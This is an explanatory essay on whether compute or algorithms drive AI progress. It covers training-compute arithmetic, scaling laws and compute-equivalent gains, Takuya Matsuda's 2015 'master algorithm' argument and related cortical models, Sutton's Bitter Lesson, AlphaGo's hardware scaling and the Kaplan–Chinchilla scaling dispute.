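# Compute and algorithms as routes to advanced AI, and whether ideas are now the bottleneck

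## What compute and algorithms are, and how they are compared

AI systems have improved because developers train them with more and more computation ("compute") and because researchers find methods that get better results from each unit of it. People disagree about which has contributed more and which now limits progress. The physicist Takuya Matsuda argued in 2015 that the hardware was nearly sufficient and that only the right algorithm was missing. Others hold that good algorithms mostly result from having bigger machines.

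"Algorithm" here means the whole recipe for training a model: the architecture of the network, the procedure that adjusts the network to the data (the optimizer), and decisions such as how large a model to build on a given budget. Researchers mostly compare algorithms with hardware by measuring both in units of computation.

### Counting computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a machine performs each second, so speed multiplied by running time gives the total. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in 24 hours, or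 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

A machine is exascale if it performs at least 10^18 FLOP/s, by convention in 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about sixteen significant digits. Simulations of weather or nuclear weapons need that precision, but neural networks mostly do not. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) did most of their training arithmetic in a 16-bit format and kept a 32-bit copy of the model's weights so that small adjustments would not be lost to rounding. Shorter numbers take up less memory, and chips can process more of them per second, so a machine's 64-bit speed understates how fast it can run AI workloads.

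How much lower precision raises a supercomputer's measured speed depends on its chips. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, took first place in June 2026 on the TOP500 list, which ranks machines by a 64-bit test. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it reached 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80% of its theoretical peak. On a second test, which allows lower precision for part of the work, it reached 7.92 exaflop/s. Frontier Enterprise's *China's LineShine supercomputer debuts as TOP500 list's No. 1* calls that 3.6-fold speedup comparatively modest and attributes it to a design without dedicated low-precision chips. Other machines show a wider gap. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025) records that SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan reached 3.3 exaflop/s on the lower-precision test. CHIE-4 was not exascale by the usual definition, since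 the only exascale machines on the list at the time were in the United States and Europe.

For language models there is a simple way to estimate training compute without looking at the machine. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. For each token the calculation first runs forward through the network, and each parameter (each adjustable number in the model) takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters, at roughly twice the cost. That makes two operations plus four:

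training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This count comes from Kaplan and colleagues. They leave out a few terms, such as the compute that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once, because these were small in the models they studied.

Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule therefore gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 2% more than their stated budget of 5.76 × 10^23. A machine sustaining 10^18 FLOP/s would need just under seven days to train the model.

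### What more compute buys

Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually comes next. When they train a series of models with increasing compute and plot the results, the loss falls along a regular curve. The simplest formula for it, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses as the definition of a scaling law, is:

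loss = floor + a × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to the measurements. The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because even a perfect model could not fully predict which word a writer will pick next. The second term is the reducible loss, which training can still lower.

How quickly the reducible loss falls as compute grows depends on the exponent α, which is small. Kaplan and colleagues found a value of about 0.05 for compute (their formula has no floor, though they note that the curve must eventually flatten). With α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A thousand times the compute cuts it by about 29%, and halving it takes roughly a million times the compute (2^20).

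Small differences in loss can go with large differences in what a model can do. Chinchilla's loss on one standard set of Wikipedia articles was about 4% lower than that of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model (calculated from the scores that Hoffmann and colleagues report). On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%. The 4% figure may overstate the improvement, because Chinchilla was trained on far more text, which may have included some of the test articles.

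Zhao stresses that such a "law" is a curve fitted to one family of experiments with comparable data, architecture and optimizer. It can hold over several orders of magnitude and then fail when a new constraint appears, such as a lack of good text. An error in the estimated floor also distorts the fitted α. The percentages above therefore illustrate the shape of the relationship and are not a forecast for any particular model.

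### How a better method moves the curve

Chinchilla and Gopher used the same amount of training compute. What changed was mainly how DeepMind divided it. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the budget to make the model 5.5 times as large and to use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 smaller models to check this, and concluded that size and tokens should grow in equal proportion, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They then built a model a quarter the size of Gopher and trained it on more than four times the text. (They also changed the optimizer, the mix of training data and the way of cutting text into tokens, so not all of the improvement need come from the new split.)

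An improvement of this kind shifts the curve of loss against compute, so the same compute gives a lower loss and the same loss takes less compute. The reduction in compute is the more useful measure because additional hardware is also measured in compute. This measure is called compute-equivalent gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the example of an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss, which has a gain of 2.

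Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, spell out how to measure it:

1. Train a model with compute C in the old way and record its performance.
2. Do the same with the improvement, again with compute C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old way would have needed to match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step is the hardest in practice, because nobody is likely to pay for a huge training run with an outdated method just to complete a comparison. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often settled for a lower bound. One of their cases is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some tests it beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about twenty times as much compute to train, so they put the gain on those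 tests at more than a factor of 20.

Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If today's methods are 3 times as efficient as those of the reference date, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP then. In the formula, 3C replaces C. With α = 0.05, this lowers the reducible loss by about 5%, as three times the hardware would.

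*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* applies the idea to two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-4. Training compute rose roughly 10,000-fold between them. If methods became 3 times as efficient each year for four years, software contributed another factor of about 80, so effective compute rose about 800,000-fold. The yearly factor of 3 is a contested estimate.

### Where the common unit breaks down

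The gain from a new method can change with scale, though the arithmetic above treats it as constant. A constant gain would make the new curve for reducible loss parallel to the old one on a graph with logarithmic axes. Suppose instead that the old method has an exponent of 0.05 and the new one 0.06. If we set the two reducible losses equal and solve for compute, we find that the gain grows in proportion to C^(1/6), where C is the compute the old method uses. A new method worth a factor of 2 at 10^18 FLOP would be worth a factor of 20 at 10^24 FLOP.

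*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old one achieves with C. The paper reports evidence that the gain grows with compute for the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The size of an improvement like that can only be stated for a particular scale. It also depends on which model the comparison starts from. Davidson and colleagues start from the new model and ask what the old method would need to catch up. This compares the methods at a higher level of performance than starting from the old model does, so it gives a larger number whenever the gain grows with scale.

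The gain also depends on the test. Better tool use helps with some tasks but not others, while more training compute tends to help with all of them. A gain of 5 on one benchmark therefore usually improves a model less overall than five times the training compute would. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human examples and preferences, is an extreme case. Davidson and colleagues estimate its gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions, but find no gain on many other language tests.

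Training compute excludes the compute used to run the model. In one technique from the same survey, a second model rates 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and submits the best. This improves the benchmark score as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but each answer takes about 200 times as much compute to produce. Part of the apparent efficiency gain therefore comes from moving computation from training to use.

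### Software is more than algorithms

Much of the literature calls any fall in the compute needed for a given capability "algorithmic progress". The research institute Epoch AI, in an essay for its newsletter, prefers "software progress", because better data also reduces the compute needed. For example, filtering junk out of a training set and encoding word order in a new way can both have this effect, and a comparison of finished models doesn't distinguish between them.

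Training on more tokens takes more compute, by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, so the quantity of data belongs under hardware. How much a model learns from each token belongs under software. This can differ greatly between two datasets of the same length, for example if one is full of duplicates or has little to do with the tasks that matter.

Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, fits this scheme badly. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from for about 3% of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation also works only below the existing frontier. If the best model in the world took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation can imitate it with much less compute, but spending another 10^25 FLOP on distillation will not produce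 a model equal to one trained with thirty times as much. An estimate of software progress that includes distilled models may therefore be measuring how fast others catch up with the leader.

### Two senses of "bottleneck"

People on both sides of the dispute talk about bottlenecks, but the word can mean two things. It can mean the input that held progress back over some past period. If a good method went unused for decades because computers were too slow for it, compute was the bottleneck in those decades. It can also mean the input that would speed progress most if it alone were increased now. The past bottleneck may not be the present one, because a shortage can end.

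The run-up to Chinchilla is a small example. Developers had gone from GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to a model with 530 billion, and had trained most of their large models on about 300 billion tokens. Anyone asking where the gains had come from would have pointed to size. Yet at Gopher's budget, the better use of the next FLOP was more text. Hoffmann and colleagues fit a version of the scaling law that makes the reason visible:

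loss = floor + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, each with its own exponent. A larger model shrinks only the first fraction. Once the second fraction makes up most of their sum, adding parameters helps very little, even if it helped a lot before. When a fixed compute budget is split optimally, a little more compute brings the same improvement whether it is used for parameters or tokens.

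Effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, so doubling either one lowers the loss by the same amount, as long as the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. Which of them is the bottleneck today then depends on how much money, time and effort each doubling takes. Finding a better method also takes compute, since researchers have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Anyone who claims that ideas are the bottleneck should therefore specify whether the field lacks ideas or the compute to test them.

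## The 2015 argument: hardware is coming and the master algorithm is missing

On 29 September 2015, WIRED magazine's Japanese edition held a conference in Tokyo called "WIRED A.I. 2015 ~ TOKYO Singularity Summit #1". The "singularity" is the point when computers overtake human intelligence, which the American futurist Ray Kurzweil expects in 2045. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry co-hosted the event, which more than 600 people attended. Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a two-part report in the magazine of the advertising agency Dentsu, covers the talks one by one.

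Takuya Matsuda was a retired Kobe University astrophysicist who had worked on relativity, fluid dynamics and computer simulation. His discussion group, the Singularity Salon, had inspired the summit. In his talk he followed Kurzweil's timetable, in which machines reach human-level general intelligence by 2029. He said that research investment in the United States, Europe and Japan was in the ratio 100:10:1, and that Japan was certain to lose if this continued. He thought a supercomputer that Motoaki Saito of PEZY Computing wanted to build offered a way out. Saito would take care of the hardware, and Matsuda asked the young people in the audience to create the software, the "master algorithms".

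The English text of the report is a machine translation, and it attributes this request to Saito. That must be a mistake, because the speaker refers to "Mr. Saito" in the third person and the remark comes in the account of Matsuda's talk. The speaker also calls for the singularity to start from Japan, which was the Salon's stated aim according to the biography printed with *The Singularity is Near*, Matsuda's keynote that October at the security conference CODE BLUE. The plural "algorithms" may also come from the translation, because Japanese nouns usually have no separate plural form. Matsuda's own slides, dated 28 October 2015, are a firmer record of his position: "Hardware will be OK. Software is our target."

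### The argument step by step

Taken together, the talk and the slides give an argument with four steps:

1. An exascale supercomputer will exist by about 2020.
2. Engineers can build a machine with 10^11 processor cores and 10^14 connections between them, which matches the number of neurons in a human brain and the number of synapses that link them.
3. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles perception, language and reasoning, runs one general learning algorithm.
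4. What is missing is therefore that algorithm, and a small group could find it.

Matsuda estimated that the last step would require 10 to 30 researchers at 30 million yen each per year for 15 years, or 4.5 to 13.5 billion yen in total, plus 25 billion yen for the machine. Even the larger team would cost only a little over half as much as the hardware. When he called software the bottleneck, he meant that nobody yet knew how to write it, not that it should get most of the money.

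The argument suited Japan, which had a hundredth of the American budget. Japan had no chance if progress depended on buying the most computers and hiring the most engineers, but a small team anywhere might find a single missing idea. Dentsu-ho's *WIRED Hosts "Singularity Summit" to Explore AI and Humanity's Future* (2015) records Matsuda's hope that brain-inspired AI and Saito's machine together could bring a "dramatic reversal" of Japan's lag behind Google and Facebook. In the abstract of his CODE BLUE keynote, Matsuda raised the possibility that the singularity would start from Japan in the 2020s, about two decades before Kurzweil's date.

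Matsuda had reasoned differently a year earlier. In *The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind* (2014), he adopted Kurzweil's forecast and its justification, the "law of accelerating returns", which extends Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to technology in general and even to the evolution of the universe. The paper does not mention a master algorithm. Matsuda thought that existing AI had plenty of factual knowledge but lacked taste, emotion and values, and that developers could supply these by raising a machine like a child, in a robot or simulated body. By the autumn of 2015 he no longer expected faster hardware to bring general intelligence without a separate discovery.

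Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 alone. An algorithm can be general and still be very complicated, in which case 30 people might not find it in 15 years. They might also need to run many large experiments to tell the right algorithm from the wrong ones, and then research compute would limit them as well as ideas. Matsuda's conclusion needs the algorithm to be simple and cheap to recognize. (Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has since made a similar claim about the scarcity of ideas, though from a very different starting point.)

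### Saito's promise

The hardware half of the argument rested on Saito, a former radiologist who had spent 20 years developing hardware. Dentsu-ho reports that he promised a machine within five years, given sufficient funding, that would be 100 times as fast as the K computer, then Japan's best-known supercomputer. According to Matsuda's introduction, PEZY had developed a supercomputer in 11 months and had taken the top three places on the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by performance per watt. Efficiency matters at this scale because the power supply limits how large a machine an operator can run, but a machine does not have to be large to lead that list.

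Saito supported the forecast with a long-run trend. He said that performance had grown a trillionfold from the first microprocessor, the Intel 4004 of 1971, to 2011 and would reach 1,126 trillion times the original by 2021. These figures are roughly 2^40 and 2^50, the results of assuming that performance doubles every year for 40 and 50 years. The 2021 figure therefore adds no evidence for that assumption.

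His larger ambition was to build a machine of "1H", his unit for the capability of one human, in a body no bigger than a human's. He planned to fit the equivalent of a brain's neurons and synapses into 800 cubic centimeters, using very thin silicon wafers and stacked chips that exchange signals through magnetic fields instead of wires. According to the shorter Dentsu-ho article, he described circuits equivalent to 7.3 billion human brains in 6 liters. That is about a billion times as dense, so either he meant a much later machine or he was misreported or mistranslated.

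The step from "as many parts as a brain" to "1H" is also uncertain, because counting cores and connections shows how many units a machine has but not how much work each must do to stand in for a neuron. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely for this reason. If the neocortex is what matters, though, the count in step 2 is generous. *Towards the cortical master algorithm for whole brain architecture* (Yamakawa, Arakawa and Takahashi, 2017) puts the human neocortex at about 14 billion neurons, roughly a seventh of the 100 billion cores in Matsuda's slides.

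### Why one algorithm might be enough

The idea that the neocortex runs a single algorithm is older than any of these plans. *Thinking Required* (2015) traces it to the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the neocortex has a simple and uniform architecture. The local circuits in the region that handles sight look much the same as those in the region that handles hearing, so the difference in what they do presumably comes from what they are connected to. A patch of cortex that receives signals from the eyes learns to see, but it would have learned to hear if it had received signals from the ears.

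If the hypothesis is right, a team could work out what one small patch does and then copy it, instead of designing separate systems for vision, speech and planning. That makes it seem plausible that a small research group could succeed.

However, similar wiring in two regions doesn't show that they carry out the same computation, just as identical hardware doesn't show that two computers are running the same program. Even *Thinking Required*, which treats the neocortex as the seat of intelligence, grants that researchers have no consensus on how it works.

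Several people nevertheless tried to write the algorithm down. Jeff Hawkins, an American entrepreneur turned brain researcher, said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins* that the neocortex makes up about 75% of the brain and runs on a "very repetitive algorithm". His company Numenta developed hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), a system that mainly learns to predict what tends to come next in a sequence of inputs. It stores each input as a pattern in which only a few of many units are active, so different patterns rarely overlap by chance. It is hierarchical because copies of the same module are stacked, with higher ones working on the output of lower ones. Two years after the summit, Yamakawa and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had implemented HTM with more than one level.

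Yuji Ichisugi, who spoke at the summit, had a different candidate. He works at AIST, a Japanese national research institute, and starts from the hypothesis that the cortex is a Bayesian network. This is a set of variables linked by probabilities, and each new observation changes how likely the others are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a cat is in the next room. If a cat is there, you hear a meow within a minute with probability 50%, and if not, something that sounds like one with probability 1%. When you do hear a meow, the chance that there is a cat rises to

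0.10 × 0.50 / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

The inference also runs the other way. Once you believe the cat is there, you expect to see fur when you open the door. In a network with many levels, evidence travels up from the senses and expectations travel down, and every part performs the same kind of calculation. Ichisugi saw this as a unified explanation for the roughly 50 areas into which anatomists divide the human cortex.

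*A Neural Network Model of Cerebral Cortex* (Ichisugi, 2008) turned the hypothesis into a model named BESOM. Its Bayesian network does the inference described above. A self-organizing map sorts inputs into categories, with similar inputs close together, and independent component analysis separates mixed signals into causes that vary independently. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to reward.

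In a technical report from the same year, *脳の情報処理原理の解明状況*, Ichisugi wrote that the neural circuit needed to run the algorithm matched the main anatomical features of the cortex so well that the model was almost certainly correct. He was still working out the details for a computer simulation. The anatomical match supports BESOM as a description of the brain, but it is much weaker evidence that a machine running BESOM would be intelligent. Testing that requires running it on hard problems and seeing what it learns. HTM and BESOM also derived different algorithms from the same uniform cortex, which weakens the anatomical argument for either.

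### Another master algorithm

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, published a popular book called *The Master Algorithm* on 22 September 2015, a week before the summit. It is unclear whether Matsuda took the phrase from him. The accounts of Matsuda's talk give no source for it, and the two men did not mean quite the same thing by it. Yamakawa and colleagues cited Domingos when they introduced the "neocortical master algorithm" in 2017.

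Domingos was looking for a learning algorithm that could derive any knowledge from data, whether or not the brain uses it. His slides for a talk on the subject, *Machine Learning and Intelligence*, divide the field into five schools. Each takes its inspiration from a different science and has solved a different problem.

| School | Inspiration | Problem it addresses | Its main method |
|---|---|---|---|
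| Symbolists | Logic, philosophy | Combining pieces of knowledge | Inverse deduction: find the rule that would make known facts follow from one another |
| Connectionists | Neuroscience | Finding which connections caused an error | Backpropagation, the backward pass that trains neural networks |
| Evolutionaries | Evolutionary biology | Discovering structure | Genetic programming: vary and recombine programs, keep the best |
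| Bayesians | Statistics | Uncertainty | Probabilistic inference |
| Analogizers | Psychology | Similarity | Kernel machines: judge a new case by its likeness to stored ones |

To illustrate the first method, he asks what else must be true, if Socrates is human, for Socrates to be mortal. The missing premise is that humans are mortal. He thinks each school has a master algorithm for its own problem, but "what we really need is a single algorithm that solves all five".

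He also sketched a master algorithm. It expresses knowledge in Markov logic, which attaches a numerical weight to each rule. A counterexample makes a situation less probable, rather than proving the rule false as it would in ordinary logic. If the rule "people with colds cough" has weight 2, then a situation in which one more person fits the rule is e^2, or about 7.4, times as probable, other things being equal. Genetic programming would search for good rules, and backpropagation would adjust the weights. The system would score its results by their probability given the data, or by whatever objective the user sets.

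This combines methods from several schools, though kernel machines have no stated role in it. Domingos presented it as unfinished. His slides end with "Much remains to be done" and a request for the audience's ideas, much like Matsuda's appeal to the young people in Tokyo. But Matsuda thought nature had already solved the problem and researchers had to find out how. Domingos listed emulating the brain as only one of five sources of ideas, alongside simulating evolution and reducing uncertainty. If he was right, a team that spent 15 years studying the cortex might find a fifth of what it needed.

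### Doubts among the other speakers

Ichisugi agreed with Matsuda that understanding the cortex was the way to human-like AI. But he told the summit that the two remaining challenges were working out the brain's algorithms and reducing the computation required. The second conflicts with "Hardware will be OK". It also seems at odds with his own 2008 report, which described BESOM as something a computer could run efficiently.

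Bayesian networks show why someone who expected exascale machines could still worry about how much computation an algorithm needs. A network of 50 yes-or-no variables has 2^50 possible states, or about 10^15. A machine that checked 10^18 states per second would finish in about a millisecond, but with 100 variables it would need some 40,000 years. A computer a hundred times faster could handle only about seven more variables in the same time. Practical methods avoid checking every state by exploiting the network's structure or accepting approximate answers, but these methods are advances in algorithms.

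How much hardware is enough depends on the algorithm. Matsuda treated the hardware as settled and the algorithm as still to be found, but nobody could know whether an exascale machine could run the master algorithm without knowing what that algorithm was. He could reply that the brain runs it on about 10^11 neurons, so a machine of similar size should be able to run it too. That reply works only if the machine imitates the brain closely enough to match its efficiency.

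Ichisugi was also more cautious about dates. In slides for a seminar three weeks after the summit, *大脳皮質とベイジアンネット* (2015), he aimed to show within five years that a cortex model could be put to practical use. He placed a machine with human-like intelligence 20 to 30 years away, with a question mark. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who gave another of the talks, cited 2040 as the median expert forecast for human-level AI. Both forecasts are well after the 2020s that Matsuda had in mind.

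Hiroshi Yamakawa, head of the AI laboratory at the Japanese internet company Dwango, disagreed about what the software would look like. In 2013 he had founded a study group on "whole brain architecture" with Ichisugi and the University of Tokyo's Yutaka Matsuo. He told Dentsu-ho shortly before the summit that advances in deep learning and neuroscience had prompted them to start it. They planned to build several machine learning modules, each corresponding to a region of the brain, and to connect them the way the brain does. In this approach, the design for connecting the modules matters as much as the modules themselves, and it allows many groups to work on different modules at once.

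Under this plan, the one-algorithm hypothesis may well hold for the neocortex, but the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the basal ganglia, which help select actions, run other algorithms. A team that found the cortical algorithm would still have to build the other parts and connect them correctly. Finding the master algorithm is therefore only part of the remaining work, which looks larger than 10 to 30 people could handle. This does not refute Matsuda, who counted whole brain architecture among his reasons for hope.

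Yamakawa and colleagues then wrote a specification for the cortical part. The algorithm would have to predict sequences, learn without labeled examples, form categories, keep information in a working memory and separate the independent causes behind its inputs. Its units would also have to stack into levels. They compared HTM, BESOM and several ordinary neural networks against this list. Most of the existing networks mainly passed information about the current state of the world up and down between levels. They lacked adequate models of the signals that control attention and the signals that carry information across time. The researchers found no computational model of the deepest of the cortex's six layers, which appears to handle control signals, and no hypothesis about its function. They concluded that neuroscientists did not yet know enough.

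A computer with a huge number of cores is fast only if the algorithm splits into pieces that run at the same time. Most methods learned by backpropagation through a whole network, as they still do, and this prevents some pieces from starting until others finish. Yamakawa and colleagues therefore required that adding processors shorten each step of the calculation. A master algorithm without that property could leave much of a machine with 10^11 cores idle, so the usefulness of Saito's hardware depended partly on the software that Matsuda wanted others to write for it.

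### A second route

Matsuda held on to the argument for several more years. In *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"?*, a discussion Dentsu published in Dentsu-ho in December 2017, he said that creating general AI required deciphering the master algorithm of the cerebral cortex and that the nation which monopolized it would gain economic and military dominance. He said this took "exceptional talent" and cited Google, which by his account had spent 50 billion yen to get Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind. That is nearly four times the upper end of the staff budget in his 2015 slides, so competition for the few people who might find the algorithm already depended on money as well.

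By then the transformer architecture had appeared, and it owed little to studies of the cortex. Ichisugi later acknowledged in *大脳皮質って何？* ("What is the cerebral cortex?") that systems such as ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion were beginning to reproduce functions of the cortex, such as recalling an image from a string of words. He suspected that they still differed greatly from human intelligence and that a better understanding of the cortex could provide clues to what was missing. Slides from 2025 on AIST's website show that his project continues. It now combines a restricted form of BESOM with a reinforcement learning method, a scheme for representing knowledge and an associative memory. This combination is closer to Yamakawa's modules than to a single algorithm.

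Matsuda changed his position more openly. *How to create a superintelligence* (Matsuda, 2022) describes two approaches to general AI. One is the biological approach he had defended since 2015, which is to find the master algorithm of the neocortex. He now suggests that this algorithm may be a dynamical Bayesian network, which extends the kind of network Ichisugi used by letting variables depend on those at the previous moment. This would help it predict sequences, one of the abilities on Yamakawa's list.

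The engineering approach starts from language models. Matsuda names the transformer, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3, and sees in them "a glimpse of real human intelligence". He argues that the key element is attention. For each word it processes, a transformer scores how relevant every other available word is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information attached to those words. In "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a trained network can give "trophy" a high weight when it processes "it". The network learns from text how to compute these weights.

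The second route weakens the third step of the 2015 argument. If engineers can reach general AI with a method they devised themselves, success no longer depends on whether the neocortex runs a single algorithm or how soon someone deciphers it. The belief that a missing method was holding AI back is better supported, because attention was a new method and became central soon after its introduction. But GPT-3 was also more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it is unclear how much of GPT-3's ability came from the architecture and how much from the computation OpenAI used to train it.

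## The case that compute drives progress

People who think compute drives progress would credit GPT-3's ability mainly to computation, and they see it as another case of an old pattern. The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back on 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use more computation are by far the most effective in the long run.

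His reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Over the few years of a typical research project, the available computers seem roughly fixed, so researchers who want quick improvements build in what they know about the subject, such as chess strategy or the sounds of a language. This helps at first, but computers soon become much faster, and a simpler method that can use the extra speed overtakes the one with the built-in knowledge.

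The first of Sutton's four examples is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, which means trying out moves, the replies to them, and so on. With about 30 legal moves in a position, looking one move further ahead can multiply the work by 30, so deep search takes a very fast machine. Most computer chess researchers had tried to capture what strong players understand about the game. According to Sutton, they dismissed the winning approach as "brute force" and objected that people didn't play that way.

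Go followed about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search, but they succeeded when they combined large-scale search with learning from games a program played against itself.

In speech recognition, the turning point was a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, a research agency of the US military. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states, each producing certain sounds with certain probabilities. These statistical systems won, though they needed much more computation. In computer vision, early researchers wrote programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Today's neural networks learn what to look for, with little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

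Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving without limit as computation increases. He partly agrees with Matsuda, because a single algorithm that can learn anything from data is the kind of general method Sutton favors. His warning against building in "how we think we think", for example in hand-made models of space or objects, doesn't rule out finding a better learning rule. But Matsuda was still looking for the essential method, while Sutton thought that researchers already had methods worth scaling up.

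In "The Bitter Lesson," Sutton picks four fields in which the computation-heavy approach had won. He includes no measurements and doesn't estimate how much of the improvement in each field came from hardware.

### AlphaGo on small and large machines

DeepMind ran the same version of its Go program, AlphaGo, on machines of very different sizes, which makes it possible to estimate how compute affects its performance. AlphaGo searches through possible moves with the help of a policy network, which suggests promising moves, and a value network, which estimates who is winning. It also plays fast simulated games to the end. Shortly before AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* drew attention to how much the program's strength depended on hardware.

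The ratings below use the Elo scale, which converts a difference in points into an expected share of wins. Each version had two seconds per move. GPUs are the graphics chips on which neural networks usually run, and CPUs are ordinary processors.

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The strongest version of AlphaGo is rated 987 points above the weakest, enough to win more than 99 games in 100 against it. Brundage described this as the difference between amateur and professional play, achieved by hardware alone. He judged that the version with one GPU was only slightly stronger than the best rival programs, which ran on much smaller machines than the full AlphaGo. He thought the same algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman player 10 or 20 years earlier.

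But the returns shrank quickly. The second GPU added 557 points, perhaps because one GPU was too slow for the search running on 48 CPUs. Going from 8 GPUs to 280, with 40 times as many CPUs, added only 278. Assuming that the returns stayed about the same, Brundage extended the trend to the longer thinking time of the upcoming match and projected that AlphaGo would play at roughly Lee's level. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, but DeepMind had also improved the program by then, so the result doesn't confirm his projection.

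DeepMind's researchers also varied the method while keeping the hardware fixed at 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. AlphaGo's rating was 2,890 with both networks and 1,457 without them. That 1,433-point difference is larger than the whole effect of hardware in the table. The version without networks did not use the GPUs, so adding more would not have helped it.

AlphaGo also relied partly on human knowledge. Brundage notes that its developers, a team of 15 to 20 people, used a large collection of human games and some hand-made features of Go positions. DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, is a better example of Sutton's lesson that general methods beat human knowledge, because it learned from self-play alone and surpassed the original.

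### The scaling experiments

Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, measured the effect of scale on language models. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. Loss fell as a power law in compute over eight orders of magnitude, with no sign of deviating from that trend at the upper end.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also found that the shape of the network mattered little. With the number of parameters fixed, varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth 40-fold changed the loss only slightly. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is some of the best evidence that scale matters more than design, though 3% is not negligible. By the paper's formula, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, so a model would have to be about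 1.5 times as large to make up a 3% difference.

Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of a larger compute budget on model size, which turned out to be wrong. In their fit, the best model size grew in proportion to C^0.73, where C is the training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5, which means that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion.

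They reached this result in three ways:

1. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and tried many sizes at each. The loss formed a valley, because a model that is too small has too little capacity and one that is too large sees too little text for the same budget. The bottom of the valley moved as C^0.49.
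3. They fitted a formula with separate terms for size and text to all the runs, which gave C^0.46.

Chinchilla beat Gopher at a compute budget about 190 times the largest one used in the second method, so the rule was useful far outside the range of the experiments it was based on.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed Kaplan's error mainly on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the model. Developers lower it gradually during training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run, so a model measured partway through looked worse than it would have if the schedule had been set to end there. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that the main cause was instead that Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, when counting parameters. Many of Kaplan's models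 were small, and in a model with 20 million parameters, that table can account for half the total.

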